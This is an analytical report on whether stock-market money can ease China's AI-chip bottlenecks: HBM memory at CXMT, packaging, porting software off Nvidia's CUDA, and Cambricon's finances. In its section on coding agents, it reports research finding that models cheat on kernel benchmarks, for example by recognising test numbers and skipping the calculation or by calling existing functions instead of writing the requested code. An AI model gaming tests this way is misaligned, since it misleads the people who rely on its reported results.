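The first C600s almost certainly carried foreign memory, so "domestic" refers at most to the making and packaging of the processor. The chip went into volume production in May 2026, but CXMT didn't begin making HBM3E, even in small quantities, until August. Mujtaba reports in *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that CXMT's HBM3, the previous generation, had slipped to the second half of 2026. MetaX could switch to CXMT's HBM3E later because the memory follows a common standard, but it would have to test the combination first.

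The same doubt applies to the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that its developer launched in July and described as fully domestic. Zhang describes its chips as Chinese-designed, which leaves open who made the memory.

Huawei is the company most likely to have an accelerator with Chinese HBM. It announced in 2025 that its Ascend 950PR would use self-designed memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, the slower of the two cases in the example above. It has since described a custom HBM in a paper for ISSCC, a leading chip conference, according to 凤凰网's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). That design is for Huawei's own processors, so it doesn't directly help MetaX or Biren. The dies in the memory stack also may not be Chinese, because a company with a DRAM factory still has to make them.

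### How far CXMT has got

CXMT said in December 2025 that it planned to begin producing HBM by the end of 2026, and it seems to have met that target. In August it made its first small batches of HBM3E in "risk production", before the process was fully proven. In October it expected to begin limited production within two months. On 5 December the investment bank Morgan Stanley reported that its checks showed volume production had begun in November, according to 林 (2026) in *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期*.

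Morgan Stanley put CXMT's yield at about 40 percent. Two days earlier, Nomura had estimated about 25 percent after final testing, and Reuters' sources had said 20 to 30 percent in October. The two banks may be measuring at different points, since some stacks that survive assembly fail the final test. The difference greatly affects output, because CXMT needs 20 dies for each good stack at a 40 percent yield and 32 at 25 percent.

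Low yields are normal at the start of production. 凤凰网 reported that Samsung and SK Hynix managed only 10 to 20 percent when they began making HBM3E in 2024. CXMT is aiming for 50 to 70 percent by the second quarter of 2027. But it is starting about two years later, and its foreign rivals have moved on to the next generation, HBM4.

CXMT's HBM3E is also slower than SK Hynix's. In tests it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, one of Reuters' sources said. Standard HBM3 delivers about 0.8 terabytes a second per stack, a third less than HBM3E. But six stacks at that speed would give an accelerator about 4.9 terabytes a second, roughly the same as Nvidia's H200, so a Chinese designer would have little reason to turn down CXMT's memory.

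A chip designer has to qualify a new memory before using it, by running samples with its own processor for long periods at different temperatures and speeds to check for errors. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing CXMT's HBM3E in August and could put it in products in 2027, according to The Standard's *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*. CXMT has since sent samples to several Chinese designers, in a standard version and one meant to improve yields. The reports don't name Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren or Iluvatar CoreX as recipients, though one or more of them may well have received samples.

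Morgan Stanley estimates that Chinese HBM3E production in 2027 will be enough for about 800,000 accelerators, which would leave more than 80 percent of the AI chips China ships that year without it. CXMT hasn't published a monthly figure for HBM, but at six stacks per accelerator, 800,000 accelerators a year would take about 400,000 stacks a month.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) would need little of CXMT's wafer capacity. Assuming an overall yield of 50 percent and about 500 dies per wafer, making 400,000 eight-layer stacks a month would use 12,800 wafers. Nomura puts CXMT's capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so HBM would take up roughly 4 percent. Yield and stacking are therefore much more likely to limit output than a shortage of DRAM wafers.

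CXMT is spending 17.1 billion yuan on an HBM stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai. It had planned to open the plant in mid-2026 but has delayed the opening to the end of the year, as 장 (2026) reported in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*.

Other Chinese memory makers are further behind or less open about their progress. Mujtaba wrote that some had begun sampling their first HBM3. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), which mainly makes flash storage, has a wafer-bonding method that Samsung and SK Hynix have licensed for their own flash chips. The method could be useful for stacking memory, but YMTC would still need good DRAM dies.

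### CXMT's own share sale

MetaX can use money from share sales to offer more for HBM, but CXMT can use it to buy the machines that make memory, so stock-market money can increase supply much more directly through CXMT. In December 2025, CXMT announced that it would sell 10.6 billion shares to raise $4.22 billion for DRAM research and better production lines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese graphics card maker Biren raises $717M in IPO* (2025). By July 2026 the target was $4.3 billion, according to Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

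CXMT's shares rose as much as 535 percent on their first day in Shanghai, making it the most valuable company listed in mainland China, according to TechNews 科技新報's *長鑫存儲 IPO 首日暴漲超過 500%，野村看好仍有 1,239% 上漲空間* (2026). As with the GPU makers, the company received none of the money from that rise.

But by then CXMT hardly needed investors' money. It had made its first annual profit, 1.9 billion yuan, only in 2025. A worldwide shortage then drove up memory prices, and in the third quarter of 2026 CXMT earned 54.4 billion yuan on revenue of 118.7 billion, according to Yicai's *直击长鑫业绩说明会* (2026). At that rate, it earns the $4.3 billion in about seven weeks and the cost of the Shanghai plant in about a month.

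Despite the stock-market boom, CXMT still had low yields at the end of the year, and its stacking plant was behind schedule. This suggests that something other than a lack of money was holding back Chinese HBM. Engineers raise yields by running wafers, finding faults and changing the process, which takes time even in a rich company.

Equipment is another limit. Two Japanese companies hold strong positions: Disco leads in the machines that grind HBM wafers, and Advantest dominates HBM testers, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国厂商如何重塑全球存储格局？* (2026), an account of a Morgan Stanley report. Morgan Stanley lists tighter export controls on equipment, materials or repairs among the main risks to CXMT. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) also describes restrictions on critical equipment as an obstacle to expansion.

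### Do high DRAM prices draw capacity away from HBM?

Ordinary memory has become extremely profitable. The world's DRAM makers took in about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, although they shipped only about 4 percent more memory, according to Counterpoint data in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). The average price reached $1.90 per gigabit, and CXMT's gross margin was 89.5 percent.

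At that price, the 24 gigabits in a typical HBM3E die would be worth about $46 as ordinary memory. At a 40 percent yield, CXMT uses 20 dies for each good HBM stack. If it made ordinary memory from the same silicon instead and 80 percent of it worked (an assumed figure), it could sell that memory for about $730. That figure rises to about $1,170 if the HBM yield is 25 percent, and falls to about $420 at SK Hynix's 70 percent. These are underestimates, because HBM needs more silicon per gigabit than ordinary memory.

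CXMT gives up a significant amount of money by making HBM at today's yields, so it has to charge a high price to make up the difference. It probably can, since its customers are already paying several times the normal price through unofficial channels. One Reuters source expected CXMT's HBM3E to cost more than comparable foreign products.

High DRAM prices are probably a minor obstacle for now. If HBM takes 4 percent of CXMT's wafers, the company could double that share and give up only another 4 percent of its ordinary output. CXMT also has reasons besides profit to make HBM. The Hefei city government and China's national chip fund backed its growth, and Alibaba, whose subsidiary was among the first to test the new memory, is a shareholder. Alibaba's stake may well help T-Head get HBM early, which would leave less for the listed GPU makers.

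A GPU maker could try to improve its place in CXMT's queue by signing a long-term contract, as several of CXMT's large customers have done. Paying in advance makes more sense at CXMT than at SMIC, because CXMT's output should grow in 2027 and a customer can ask for part of the increase. But CXMT has little use for a small customer's cash, so it may put more value on a firm order or on engineers to help with testing.

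### Making do without HBM

Designers can use other kinds of memory, but with lower speed. The table applies the earlier calculation, with 37 gigabytes read per token, to some possible designs.

| Memory | Total bandwidth | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 8 packages of LPDDR5X, used in phones | 0.7 TB/s | 18 |
| 16 chips of GDDR7, used in gaming cards | 1.8 TB/s | 48 |
| 6 stacks at HBM3 speed | 4.9 TB/s | 133 |
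| 6 stacks at full HBM3E speed | 7.4 TB/s | 199 |

For a Chinese company, LPDDR is the most practical substitute for HBM because CXMT already makes it well. CXMT's LPDDR5X runs at up to 10,667 megabits a second per connection, the same as mainstream flagship products from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Yicai. A package with 64 connections delivers about 85 gigabytes a second, so reaching 1.6 terabytes a second would take 19 packages, which are hard to fit around one processor. But LPDDR is cheaper than HBM per gigabyte and uses little power, so it suits smaller models and services where users can wait. CXMT's newer LPDDR6 is already in volume production for phones, and the company sees a use for it in servers.

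GDDR is faster. It sits on the circuit board and needs no advanced packaging. Moore Threads used an older version in its S4000 accelerator. The gaming card used for the table's figure has only 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for the 37 gigabytes in the example, though designers can fit more. The same three foreign companies lead the GDDR market. The HBM rule doesn't cover GDDR, but the Entity List still restricts what Biren and Moore Threads can buy.

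Switching to ordinary memory also means competing with everyone else who needs it. Morgan Stanley estimates that the world's DRAM supply will fall about 17 percent short of demand in 2026 and 15 percent in 2027. A GPU maker that switched would face a worldwide shortage instead of one that mostly affects China, but it could at least buy the memory legally.

Larger on-chip memory is the fastest option but uses the most silicon. The American company Groq put about 230 megabytes on a chip that reads it at 80 terabytes a second, far faster than any HBM. But holding V3's 671 gigabytes would take more than 2,900 such chips. Groq used a 14-nanometre process, which is easier for Chinese factories than 7 nanometres, but thousands of large chips per model would still use a great many wafers. A moderate amount of on-chip memory is more useful, because it holds the data the processor needs most often,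 so the processor reads from HBM less.

A chip designed only for running finished models can save HBM in another way. Running a model has two stages. The accelerator first processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory bandwidth, because it can handle many tokens together. It then generates the answer, which needs more bandwidth. An operator can use chips with cheaper memory for the first stage and keep those with HBM for the second. In 2025 Nvidia announced a chip for the first stage, the Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7.

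Research money is useful here because the GPU makers can design such chips themselves. MetaX is planning one, though it had barely begun to spend the budget by June 2026. Smaller number formats offer a quicker gain. Storing the parameters in 4 bits instead of 8 cuts the reading in the example to 18.5 gigabytes per token. At 3.2 terabytes a second, that doubles the limit to about 173 tokens a second without extra memory, though it loses some precision.

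None of these substitutes works as well for training large models, because training needs a lot of fast memory for both the parameters and the intermediate results. A company that wants to sell training chips still needs HBM.

### Packaging should be easier

Once a GPU maker has processors and HBM, a packager has to join them. Biren's BR100 used TSMC's CoWoS method for this, so when Biren lost access to TSMC, it lost its packaging as well as its wafers.

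The packager uses thousands of tiny bumps to bond the processor and memory stacks to the interposer, the wired slice of silicon beneath them. If one bond fails in a device with six stacks, the packager may have to throw away all six along with a working processor. Raising the packaging yield from 90 to 95 percent would save about 5 of these devices in every 100, including 30 memory stacks that the GPU maker would struggle to replace.

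Several Chinese companies can do this type of packaging, including JCET, Tongfu Microelectronics and SJ Semiconductor. SJ Semiconductor, the specialist among them, says it took about 85 percent of mainland China's revenue from such packaging in 2024. In October 2025 it applied to raise 4.8 billion yuan in Shanghai, mainly for more lines that package several chips together, so investors' money can directly fund supply here too.

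The packagers' capacity for AI accelerators is hard to establish because companies report it together with simpler work, but China's need is easier to estimate. An interposer for a large accelerator might measure about 2,000 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for roughly 25. China may have enough domestic HBM3E for 800,000 accelerators in 2027. Packaging them at a 90 percent yield would take about 3,000 interposer wafers a month. For comparison, SMIC's total capacity grew by about 43,000 wafers a month in the past year.

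The technology is also less demanding. The wiring on an interposer is many times coarser than the circuits on a 7-nanometre processor, so a factory can print it in a single pass with old lithography machines. Chinese companies can still buy or make much of the equipment. The October figures for CXMT, 70 percent for stacking and 30 percent for the dies, also suggest that Chinese companies can master joining chips more easily than making them, although the source for these figures is weak.

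Packagers need some of the same Japanese grinders and testers as CXMT, and the delay at CXMT's Shanghai plant shows that a well-funded building project can still run late. According to Zhang, analysts in November 2026 still counted advanced packaging, HBM and manufacturing capacity among the limits on China's output of AI chips.

Still, a packager can probably turn a large prepayment into new capacity faster than SMIC can. MetaX deals with several packagers, so it can choose which to prepay. The best time for the GPU makers to pay is before CXMT's output grows in 2027, because new packaging lines need months of trial runs, many of which can use dummy memory stacks instead of real ones.

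## Can money loosen the hold of Nvidia's CUDA software?

Money should go further in software than in wafers or memory, because a company can write software without an export licence or a foreign machine. Researchers have trained a language model on MetaX's chips at about 90% of the efficiency they got from an older Nvidia chip. The remaining work is a stream of small jobs, because each new AI model brings operations that someone has to optimize for every Chinese chip. AI coding agents now do some of that work. But the GPU makers also need many people to use their chips, and export controls have probably brought them more users than their own spending has.

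### How CUDA keeps its users

An AI company that has always used Nvidia can't immediately run its existing programs on Chinese accelerators. The programs call CUDA functions by name to reserve memory, copy data and start kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU itself. Someone must first change those calls or supply functions that behave the same way.

The company also relies on Nvidia's libraries of ready-made kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for common neural-network operations. According to *MusaCoder*, a paper from Moore Threads (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), these libraries run standard operations at close to the best possible speed but lag behind the new combinations of operations in the latest models. Developers fill the gaps by writing their own kernels, usually for Nvidia's chips first.

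When a program gives wrong answers or runs slowly, engineers use debuggers and profilers to find out why. Nvidia's tools are mature and its users have already met most of the common faults, so engineers can often find an answer online. On a newer platform, the same fault can take days to resolve. The engineers at a company considering a switch also learned on CUDA, as did most of the people it could hire.

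New models strengthen CUDA's hold. Laboratories normally test a new model's code on Nvidia's chips before releasing it, so Nvidia's customers can use the model on the day it comes out, while other chipmakers have to adapt the code first. Customers who want the newest models therefore buy Nvidia's chips, which gives the next laboratory a reason to test on them first. MetaX tells its shareholders that users' habits are one of the reasons Chinese GPU makers still lose money.

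### Translate, imitate or hide

Moore Threads offers a tool called Musify that translates CUDA source code for MUSA, the company's own platform. It replaces function calls, compiler commands and the commands that start kernels with their MUSA equivalents. Much of this is renaming. For example, an instruction that ends in ".cuda()" becomes one that ends in ".musa()". When Cheng and colleagues, who are researchers at Moore Threads, used Musify to convert some example kernels, they compiled and checked every result and kept only those that passed.

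MetaX imitates CUDA instead. Its MXMACA software accepts the original CUDA calls and redirects them to MetaX's own functions. Customers don't have to maintain two versions of a program, but MetaX has to follow every change Nvidia makes to CUDA.

The third approach is to support the software frameworks that developers already use. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a framework that lets them describe a model in a few lines of Python, and many companies serve finished models with a program called vLLM. If a GPU maker connects its kernels to these frameworks, its customers may never use CUDA. Biren Technology supports both through its BIRENSUPA software, along with SGLang, a rival of vLLM, and the Chinese framework PaddlePaddle. MetaX and Moore Threads also support frameworks, so the three approaches overlap in practice.

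### Attention on each route

The differences are easiest to see in attention, the operation with which a language model relates each token to the earlier ones. For token t, the model compares a query q with the key k of every token s up to that point, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values v:

o_t = Σ exp(q_t · k_s) v_s / Σ exp(q_t · k_s)

A simple program calculates all the scores, writes them to memory and reads them back for the averaging. A text of 16,384 tokens produces about 268 million scores in each of the many parallel copies of attention, called heads. Each score takes two bytes, so writing and reading them moves about 1.07 gigabytes. That takes 0.67 milliseconds on a chip with 1.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, while the arithmetic takes about 0.46 milliseconds at 300 teraflops.

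A better kernel, of the type known as FlashAttention, works through the text in small blocks and keeps each block's scores in the chip's fast internal memory. It never writes the full set of scores out, so the arithmetic takes up nearly all the time. In this example the simple program needs about 1.13 milliseconds, two and a half times as long. (The figures assume that every chip reaches its theoretical speed, which none does.)

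The best block size depends on how much internal memory a chip has and how it groups its calculations. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip can therefore give the right answer on another chip but run slowly.

| Route | What happens to attention | Where it loses speed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (Musify) | The tool converts the Nvidia kernel's source code, and a compiler builds it for MUSA | The block sizes still suit Nvidia's chip, and engineers must rewrite any low-level Nvidia instructions by hand |
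| Compatible interface (MXMACA) | A call to a standard library goes to MetaX's own attention kernel | Little if MetaX has tuned that kernel; a customer's own kernel has the same problem as a translated one |
| Framework (PyTorch, vLLM) | The framework picks the chipmaker's attention kernel | If no suitable kernel exists, the framework may fall back on the simple method |

All three routes require someone to write or tune a fast attention kernel for the Chinese chip. The routes differ mainly in how much of that work the customer has to do.

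### What Nvidia's licence forbids

Nvidia's licence for the CUDA toolkit restricts translating software for other companies' hardware, though less than its reputation suggests. It bars users from decompiling or disassembling the output of Nvidia's tools for that purpose. It also allows the toolkit to be used only for developing applications that run on systems with Nvidia GPUs.

The ban on translating output is aimed at compiled programs. Some tools can run a compiled CUDA application on a different chip, even if the user doesn't have the source code. Musify starts from source code, which belongs to whoever wrote it, and a company can compile its own source with Moore Threads' tools without decompiling anything of Nvidia's. Moore Threads said in 2024 that the clause didn't affect MUSA or Musify, and on a plain reading that seems right.

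Nvidia's libraries are harder to avoid. A customer can't simply copy cuDNN to a Chinese accelerator, so the GPU maker has to write a replacement. A compatible interface such as MXMACA also raises the question of whether Nvidia owns the names and structure of its functions. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Google's copying of parts of the Java programming interface was fair use. That ruling is encouraging for imitators, but it doesn't bind Chinese courts. For customers in China, the licence is probably a minor obstacle compared with the engineering. It could matter more if the GPU makers make a serious effort to sell abroad.

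### What training on Chinese GPUs has achieved

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of the listed companies' chips. The team, mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other research institutes, trained two language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, on hundreds of MetaX C550 GPUs. Two of its members work for MetaX. The team started from Alibaba's already trained Qwen2.5-7B model and changed how it handles attention. This took about 150 billion tokens of text, roughly 2 percent of what training from scratch would usually take.

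Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), a measure used in papers such as *MegaScale* (2024), is the share of a cluster's theoretical speed that it reaches in training. The smaller model reached an MFU of 23.4 percent on the C550 and, with the work arranged the same way, 25.8 percent on Nvidia's A800, a version of its 2020 A100 chip for the Chinese market.

Each C550 processed 1,558 tokens a second. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the figures imply a peak of roughly 300 teraflops, close to the A800's 312. The high MFU, which would be less impressive on a slow chip, therefore can't be explained that way. MetaX came within about a tenth of an Nvidia chip of similar theoretical speed, even though the team had to use older software versions with the MetaX chips.

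That comparison was small, since the arrangement the team describes needs only 32 GPUs. Keeping thousands busy is much harder. The larger model was trained with an arrangement that implies 512 GPUs. One training session ran for more than two weeks without interruption.

Other parts of the project went less smoothly. When the team split long texts across several servers, some jobs ran out of memory or deadlocked, with GPUs waiting for each other indefinitely. This happened partly because operations piled up faster than the chips could finish them, and the team fixed it by making the GPUs wait for one another at set points. MetaX's software also didn't work with recent versions of PyTorch or Triton, a language for writing kernels without CUDA. The team had to use smaller blocks and try fewer settings when tuning its kernels, which made them somewhat slower.

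Pan and colleagues also timed individual operations on MetaX's C550 and Nvidia's A100. Over a whole block of the model, the two chips' times were within 2 percent of each other. The C550 was about 6 percent faster on the large matrix multiplications and roughly level on a form of attention that looks only at nearby tokens. But it took 24 to 55 percent longer on linear attention, a newer method that avoids comparing every pair of tokens. MetaX had tuned the standard operations well enough that a customer with an ordinary model would hardly notice a difference, but researchers who invent new kinds of model would see one straight away.

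*SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), a paper on the successor models, reports that the first project needed custom training frameworks, operator libraries and ways of dividing the work for MetaX's hardware.

MetaX's own claim of 60 to 80 percent is about three times what Pan and colleagues measured. MetaX has since improved its software, and it trained a different kind of model. The A800's low score also suggests the SpikingBrain design is hard to run efficiently on any chip. Even so, the claim is high enough to need an outside test, with the counting method explained.

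The evidence for the other companies is thinner. Cheng and colleagues at Moore Threads trained two coding models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters, on 512 MTT S5000 accelerators across 64 servers. They too started from existing Qwen models. The work included reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, the system runs them and the results guide further training. This is a demanding test of a software stack because training, text generation and program testing all have to work together. The S5000 completed the work, but the account of the set-up doesn't include the running time or utilisation needed to judge how efficiently it did so.

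Biren reports that several model developers have trained multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, on clusters of about a thousand of its accelerators. It says the results were as accurate as on "industry incumbent" products and that training was significantly faster. It doesn't name the incumbent chip or the customers, and gives no figures for utilisation, duration or failures. A new Biren accelerator could easily beat an old Nvidia one, so the claim is weak evidence of how good the software is.

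### What the companies count instead

MetaX and Biren each say they support more than a thousand AI models. MetaX also reports that it has released over 500 manuals and other documents, and that all nine universities in China's elite C9 group use its MXMACA software in teaching. According to the company, its open-source community recorded more than 110 million calls to its online interface between February 2025 and late July 2026.

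These figures measure reach, some of them poorly. The 110 million calls average about 2.4 a second, which a few automated programs could generate. A model counts as "supported" if it runs, however slowly. The university courses may prove the most valuable in the long run, because graduates who already know MXMACA cost less to train, but it will take years to find out.

Software can run on a GPU without running well. Pan and colleagues used the C550 to process long texts with Qwen2.5-7B, first with the general-purpose Hugging Face software and then with vLLM, which developers built for speed. Both programs would count as supported, but vLLM was faster only on the shorter text. It took 6.4 seconds against 8.0 at 32,000 tokens, and 45.1 seconds against 38.5 at 128,000.

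### Have coding agents made porting cheap?

If AI can write kernels, Nvidia's lead in hand-tuned code should be worth less. Biren has built its software work around this idea. Its SUPACODE platform uses several AI agents to analyse a new model, tune its operations, improve communication between chips and diagnose faults. Biren says the agents substantially shorten this work, and that it has adapted dozens of leading models on the day of their release, including DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K2.6. It hasn't published how long the work took before it used the agents, or how fast the adapted models run.

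Moore Threads has published more, including tests of MusaCoder, a coding model that Cheng and colleagues trained to write kernels for both CUDA and MUSA. They tested it on KernelBench, a set of 250 programming tasks in which the model gets a PyTorch program and has to write a kernel that does the same thing. They counted an attempt as "faster" only if it was correct and beat PyTorch's ordinary mode by more than 10 percent.

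| Model | Correct attempts, CUDA | Correct attempts, MUSA | Faster attempts, CUDA | Faster attempts, MUSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.9% | 56.9% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 66.4% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| MusaCoder, 27 billion parameters | 88.6% | 81.7% | 15.0% | 12.5% |

DeepSeek's general-purpose model did about as well on MUSA as on CUDA, even though it must have been trained on far more CUDA code. This is probably because MUSA resembles CUDA so closely that knowledge of one carries over to the other. Imitating Nvidia may therefore make it easier for both human programmers and AI models to write code for MUSA.

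Platforms with a different design get less of this benefit. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) tested seven models on 285 tasks across several types of chip and found that the models' performance varied widely between platforms. Giving the models examples of the same kind of operation helped considerably with AscendC, the language for Huawei's accelerators. Those models are now old, but the finding suggests good example code is worth paying for.

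Speed is the weaker part of the MusaCoder results. Only one attempt in eight ran faster than PyTorch on Moore Threads' chips, and only one in thirty did on the hardest tasks, which resemble whole models. But an engineer can ask for a hundred kernels, test them all and keep the best, so a low success rate matters less than it would with human programmers.

Tests can also overstate how well the agents perform. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often cheat, for example by recognising a test's specific numbers and skipping the calculation. It also found that 28 percent of the best model's kernels increased peak memory use. That is a difficult trade-off for Chinese GPU makers, who have trouble buying enough fast memory.

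*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the toughest test so far. The Alibaba team recorded which operations took up time on more than 10,000 accelerators serving real users, some of them Nvidia H20s and the rest an unnamed chip from another maker. They chose 30 operations and weighted each by its share of the time, with attention alone making up 36 percent.

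They compared each kernel with the shortest time the hardware would allow:

T = max(F/P, M/β)

Here F is the number of calculations, P the chip's peak speed, M the amount of data to move and β the memory bandwidth. An operation can't finish before the chip has done all the calculations and moved all the data, so the slower of the two limits its speed. The best of six coding agents reached a weighted average of 10.7 percent of this limit, and none matched the kernels Alibaba already used.

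Many answers that passed the correctness tests also contained little new code. One model, Qwen3.7-Max, passed 85 percent of the tests but wrote only 44 percent of its code in the language the researchers had asked for. Often it called PyTorch's existing functions instead. That doesn't help on a new chip, where someone still has to write the kernels behind those functions.

Yang and colleagues then built a specialised agent that repeatedly measures and revises each kernel, starting over when it gets stuck. It can also consult 298 files of example kernels and 244 documents on optimisation. In a smaller trial, this agent beat Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations. Yang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary agents lacked hardware knowledge more than programming skill.

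A GPU maker with money can produce the missing knowledge by paying its engineers to document the chip and write examples. It can also set aside accelerators for the agents to test on. Moore Threads, for example, used reinforcement learning on its S5000s to raise MusaCoder's share of faster MUSA kernels from 5.2 to 12.5 percent. Coding models have improved since these tests, so agents can probably do more now than the figures suggest.

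A fast kernel may do little to speed up a whole model. *KForge* (2026), which describes a system that writes kernels for four accelerators, notes that most benchmarks test kernels one at a time and don't measure their effect on complete models. If attention takes 36 percent of the running time and an agent doubles its speed, the whole job takes only 18 percent less time. Agents have made it cheap to get a model running on a Chinese chip, but making it run fast still takes experts, though fewer than before.

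### Nine software stacks instead of one

When Nvidia's engineers tune an operation for one family of chips, every customer benefits. In China, Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and the five newly listed GPU makers each maintain their own software stack. If all nine tune the 30 operations in Alibaba's test, that makes 270 jobs, compared with Nvidia's 30. Cheng and colleagues call the cost of moving and optimising new operations across such platforms a major problem.

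This also makes more work for customers. A data centre that buys from Moore Threads one year and Biren the next needs engineers who know both, and a laboratory that wants to release a model for every Chinese chip must run nine sets of tests. Most laboratories will test on one or two, probably starting with Huawei because it has the most users.

A common compiler could remove much of the duplication. Developers would write each kernel once in a shared language such as Triton, and each chipmaker would supply only the last step, which turns the kernel into instructions for its own chip. MetaX already has such a compiler for Triton, and Pan and colleagues used it for their linear attention. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence leads a wider effort, FlagOS, which includes a shared library of Triton kernels and a compiler for chips from many Chinese makers.

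But linear attention was also the operation on which MetaX lost the most speed. A shared language saves developers from rewriting the kernel, but the compiler still has to adapt it to each chip, and good compilers take years to mature. So shared kernels will tend to be slower at first than those a company tunes for its own chips. That gives each GPU maker a reason to keep its best work private, even though all would gain from a strong common platform.

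National standards address another part of the problem, using several makers' chips together. Biren led the development of a standard for training one model on accelerators from different companies, which was awaiting publication in August 2026. It is also leading the drafting of a standard for running finished models. Such standards would let a customer add new chips without throwing away the old ones.

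In mixed training clusters, fast accelerators have to wait for slow ones. *SIGMA* (2025) reports a training run on 2,048 accelerators of a new type in which two slow participants held throughput to 85 percent of its best level. Throughput rose to 98 percent after engineers dealt with them. A cluster that mixes chips from two companies would have hundreds of slow participants unless the software gave each chip the right amount of work.

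Mixing chips from different companies works better for running models, because one company's chip can process the prompt and another's can generate the answer. Biren has adapted its software for this arrangement.

CUDA itself serves as a sort of common standard, since MXMACA accepts CUDA code and Musify translates it. That reduces the fragmentation, but Nvidia still controls the standard, and its rivals are always working from the previous version.

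### Running models is easier to move than training them

A company that runs a chatbot can switch chips without asking its users to change anything, because they don't know which chip is used. The company also needs fewer operations. In the Alibaba data, the top ten operations accounted for about 80 percent of the weighted time, so a GPU maker that tunes ten operations well has covered most of the work. A company serving one popular model needs even fewer.

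Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, and constant communication among all the chips. Researchers also keep changing the model, so they need new kernels more often. Errors can do more damage, too. If a server fails while answering a question, the user can ask again, but a small numerical error in training can spread for weeks before anyone notices. In the run that *SIGMA* describes, engineers found signs at step 6,000 of a problem that would have wrecked the model by about step 30,000.

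The speed measurements don't show a clear difference between running a finished model and training one. When Pan and colleagues ran their finished 7-billion-parameter model, the C550 reached about three-quarters of the A100's speed on texts of around 1,000 tokens and 93 percent on texts of 16,000. In training, it reached about 91 percent of the A800's efficiency. So finished models are easier to move mainly because moving them takes less engineering and carries less risk.

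Customers who run models are also more sensitive to price. A laboratory may accept a slow training run if it has no other chips, but a company that sells answers by the million tokens loses money on every answer if its kernels are poor. Getting a model to run is easier than tuning it, but competition pushes GPU makers to do the tuning. Some improvements have nothing to do with CUDA. Biren's software, for example, stores earlier calculations from long conversations so that the chip doesn't have to repeat them, and it finds what it needs there more than 95 percent of the time.

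### Money, time or users?

Money can pay for kernel engineers, documentation, test clusters and staff who help customers move their programs off CUDA. MetaX's selling expenses rose 73 percent in the first half of 2026, to 127 million yuan, partly because of spending on its developer community. Those expenses were still only about a quarter of its research budget. Biren, by contrast, has a large software budget but has been slow to spend it.

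Software can also make up for scarce hardware. *SIGMA* reports that 12 weeks of improvements to training software raised peak MFU from 10.4 to 21.1 percent. Doubling the useful work from 2,048 accelerators is worth about as much as adding another 2,048. For a Chinese GPU maker that can't get more wafers or HBM, a few months of tuning may be the cheapest way to add computing power.

Those 12 weeks also show why time matters. Engineers have to run a real workload, find the slowest part, fix it and run it again, and each fix exposes the next problem. A company can put more people on the task, but faults that appear after two weeks of continuous training still take at least two weeks to find.

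Users are the hardest thing for a GPU maker to buy. They bring workloads that its own engineers wouldn't think of, report faults and write code that others can reuse. The SpikingBrain team did all of this for MetaX, and the list of problems it found is probably more useful to the company than support for another hundred models. Discounts and free engineering help can attract such users, but US export controls have done far more to attract them by making Nvidia's best chips hard to get.

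That advantage could disappear if the US government lets Nvidia sell more chips in China. The Chinese GPU makers have made it easy to leave CUDA by making their software as similar to it as they can, so a customer who moved to MetaX with few code changes could move back just as easily.

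## What did Cambricon's share sales buy?

Cambricon's first two share sales mainly kept the company going through years of losses. It joined Shanghai's STAR Market in July 2020, more than five years before Moore Threads and MetaX, so it has the longest record of how a Chinese AI chip designer uses stock-market money. The two sales, in 2020 and 2023, raised about 4.1 billion yuan in total, and the company lost 3.8 billion between 2020 and 2024. Its revenue rose sharply only at the end of 2024, when it had found a new manufacturer and large internet companies began buying its chips.

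Chen Tianshi, a former researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, founded Cambricon in Beijing in 2016. It designs its accelerators only for AI, so they aren't GPUs, but it is fabless and needs the same wafers, memory and packaging as the GPU makers.

### Six years of results

The figures below are in millions of yuan. Those from 2023 on come mostly from Cambricon's 2025 annual report and its third-quarter 2026 report.

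| Year | Net proceeds of share sales | Revenue | Research spending | Net profit | Inventories at end of period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2,500 | 459 | 768 | −435 | – |
| 2021 | 0 | 721 | 1,136 | −825 | – |
| 2022 | 0 | 729 | 1,523 | −1,257 | – |
| 2023 | 1,649 | 709 | 1,118 | −848 | – |
| 2024 | 0 | 1,174 | 1,072 | −452 | 1,774 |
| 2025 | 3,953 | 6,497 | 1,169 | 2,059 | 4,944 |
| January–September 2026 | 0 | 9,526 | 1,225 | 3,715 | 11,665 |

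(The research figures for 2024 and 2025 leave out the cost of share awards, and the one for 2026 includes it.)

Cambricon's research spending didn't rise after the second share sale. It fell 27 percent in 2023 and slightly more in 2024. With revenue stuck at around 700 million yuan for three years, the company probably couldn't afford to spend more, and without the share sales it would have had to cut research much further.

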